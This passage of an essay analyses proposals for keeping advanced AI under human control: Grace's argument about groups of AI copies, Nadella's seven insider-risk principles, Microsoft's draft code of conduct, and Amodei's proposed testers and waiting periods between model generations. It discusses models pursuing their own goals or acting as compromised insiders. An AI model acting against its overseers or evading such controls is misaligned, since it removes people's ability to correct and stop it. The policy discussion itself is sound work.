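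A more serious reply is that machines can form groups too. Grace partly concedes this, and expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The argument about von Neumann is then much weaker, because a developer could run many copies of an AI system as capable as he was. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, a million copies working ten times as fast as people would do that much thinking in eleven days. They still wouldn't have a bomb by then, because most of the project's workers built and ran enormous factories, and faster thinking does little to speed up physical work such as pouring concrete. Groups of copies would therefore overtake human institutions soonest in work that consists mainly of thought, such as software and mathematics.

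Grace also compares AI systems with corporations. Large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual could, yet societies mostly keep them under control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company consists of people who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Even Hall needed help from a friend and several couriers. A company made up of copies of one model might contain no one who would object.

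These replies don't refute Grace's main point for machines that are few or only slightly better than people. Grace thinks the outcome depends on how much AI thinking there is in total and how much of it serves the machines' own goals. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

Keeping machines weak by denying them access also requires people to withhold that access, and many are granting it instead. Nadella (2026) observes in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies already give models their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions.

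### Nadella's insiders

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposes that companies treat advanced models as they treat powerful employees. He does not assume that models are malicious. His argument is that any capable insider can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so a company should plan for both. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", which is divided authority under another name. Each of his seven principles has a close equivalent in how organisations handle people:

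| Nadella's principle | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|
| No important outcome depends on one model, and no model verifies its own work | A second opinion |
| Every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read | Account books |
| The organisation keeps testing the whole system, including how it fails | Safety inspections |
| The organisation decides what a model may see and do | Limited signing rights |
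| Whoever validates the work is independent of the model | Outside auditors |
| An authorised person can always stop a model in the middle of a task | Power to suspend an employee |
| Companies tell those affected about failures and share the lessons | Accident reports in aviation |

The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) objects that this leaves the cost and the liability with the buyers. Nadella more or less agrees about responsibility, since he writes that customers remain responsible whatever assurances a supplier gives. But an agency that sends a nurse to a hospital has to check the nurse's qualifications first, and the hospital then makes its own checks. Nadella's essay is mostly about the buyer's checks, which correspond to the hospital's. A small firm that buys a model lacks the staff and expertise to do the supplier's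 checks too.

Hall's spying is a warning about precautions against insiders. They limit what one person can do, but they don't reliably identify which person is a threat.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. The code's main aim is to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence. Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

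The human model for this is the professional code or staff handbook. Grace noted that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Microsoft hopes to avoid the kind of creative rebels that James Gallagher regretted not finding among Hunter's graduates.

Professional codes work partly because people who break them can lose their income, as when a medical board takes away a doctor's licence. A model has no similar incentive. Microsoft wants the code to guide how it develops its models, which makes the code more like an upbringing than a regulation. Upbringings do not always have the intended result, even when a parent plans in detail how a child will turn out, as Boris Sidis did for his son.

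Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, criticises the code for binding the models Microsoft makes but not the models from other companies that Microsoft hosts for its customers. A hospital would have the same problem if it had strict rules for its own doctors and none for visiting ones. Suleyman has called for wider coordination, which he said in an interview for *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) would mean companies disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

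### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants outsiders to have legal power over the companies themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but proposes five principles for legislation. Parekh gives the details. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
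- Government or licensed private testers could block a model's release, or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

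The licensed testers rely on credentials and divided authority, and the final principle is staged trust. Amodei models the testers on bank supervisors, which is a good choice because supervisors often know less about a bank's trades than its traders do and get their influence from the law. But bank supervisors have a mixed record. Federal Reserve supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make it fix them in time. Testers who can block a model would have a stronger tool, provided they were willing to use it against a company that said it was losing a race.

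The waiting period resembles an employee's probation and deals directly with the difference in speed between people and machines. It would slow companies more when they are building models quickly. Suppose each model helps to build the next. If building one takes 30 days, a company could get through about twelve generations in a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce that to three. If building one takes a year, the same wait would make each generation take only a quarter longer.

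Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would still allow about eight generations a year in the fast case. It has also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

### Who should set the pace?

Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" elsewhere. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to serve itself (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also raises the possibility that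 the companies want to keep out competitors.

The law would exempt companies far from the frontier, including most start-ups. It would still apply to a company that was about to catch up, which is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. The charge is therefore plausible, but a law can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good. The merits of this one depend more on who appoints and pays the testers than on Amodei's motives.

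China is a harder problem. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not also wait, each 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead. This is the upper limit, because American companies could keep using their older models for research during the wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different objection to Amodei's September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, took nearly the opposite view that month. Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, and Sacks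 told Amodei to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission.

Investors can sometimes reward self-restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the delays, though one morning's trading is little evidence of how investors will respond over several years. And when a company restrains itself, no one else can stop it from changing its mind. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could end its 14-day wait whenever a competitor got too close.
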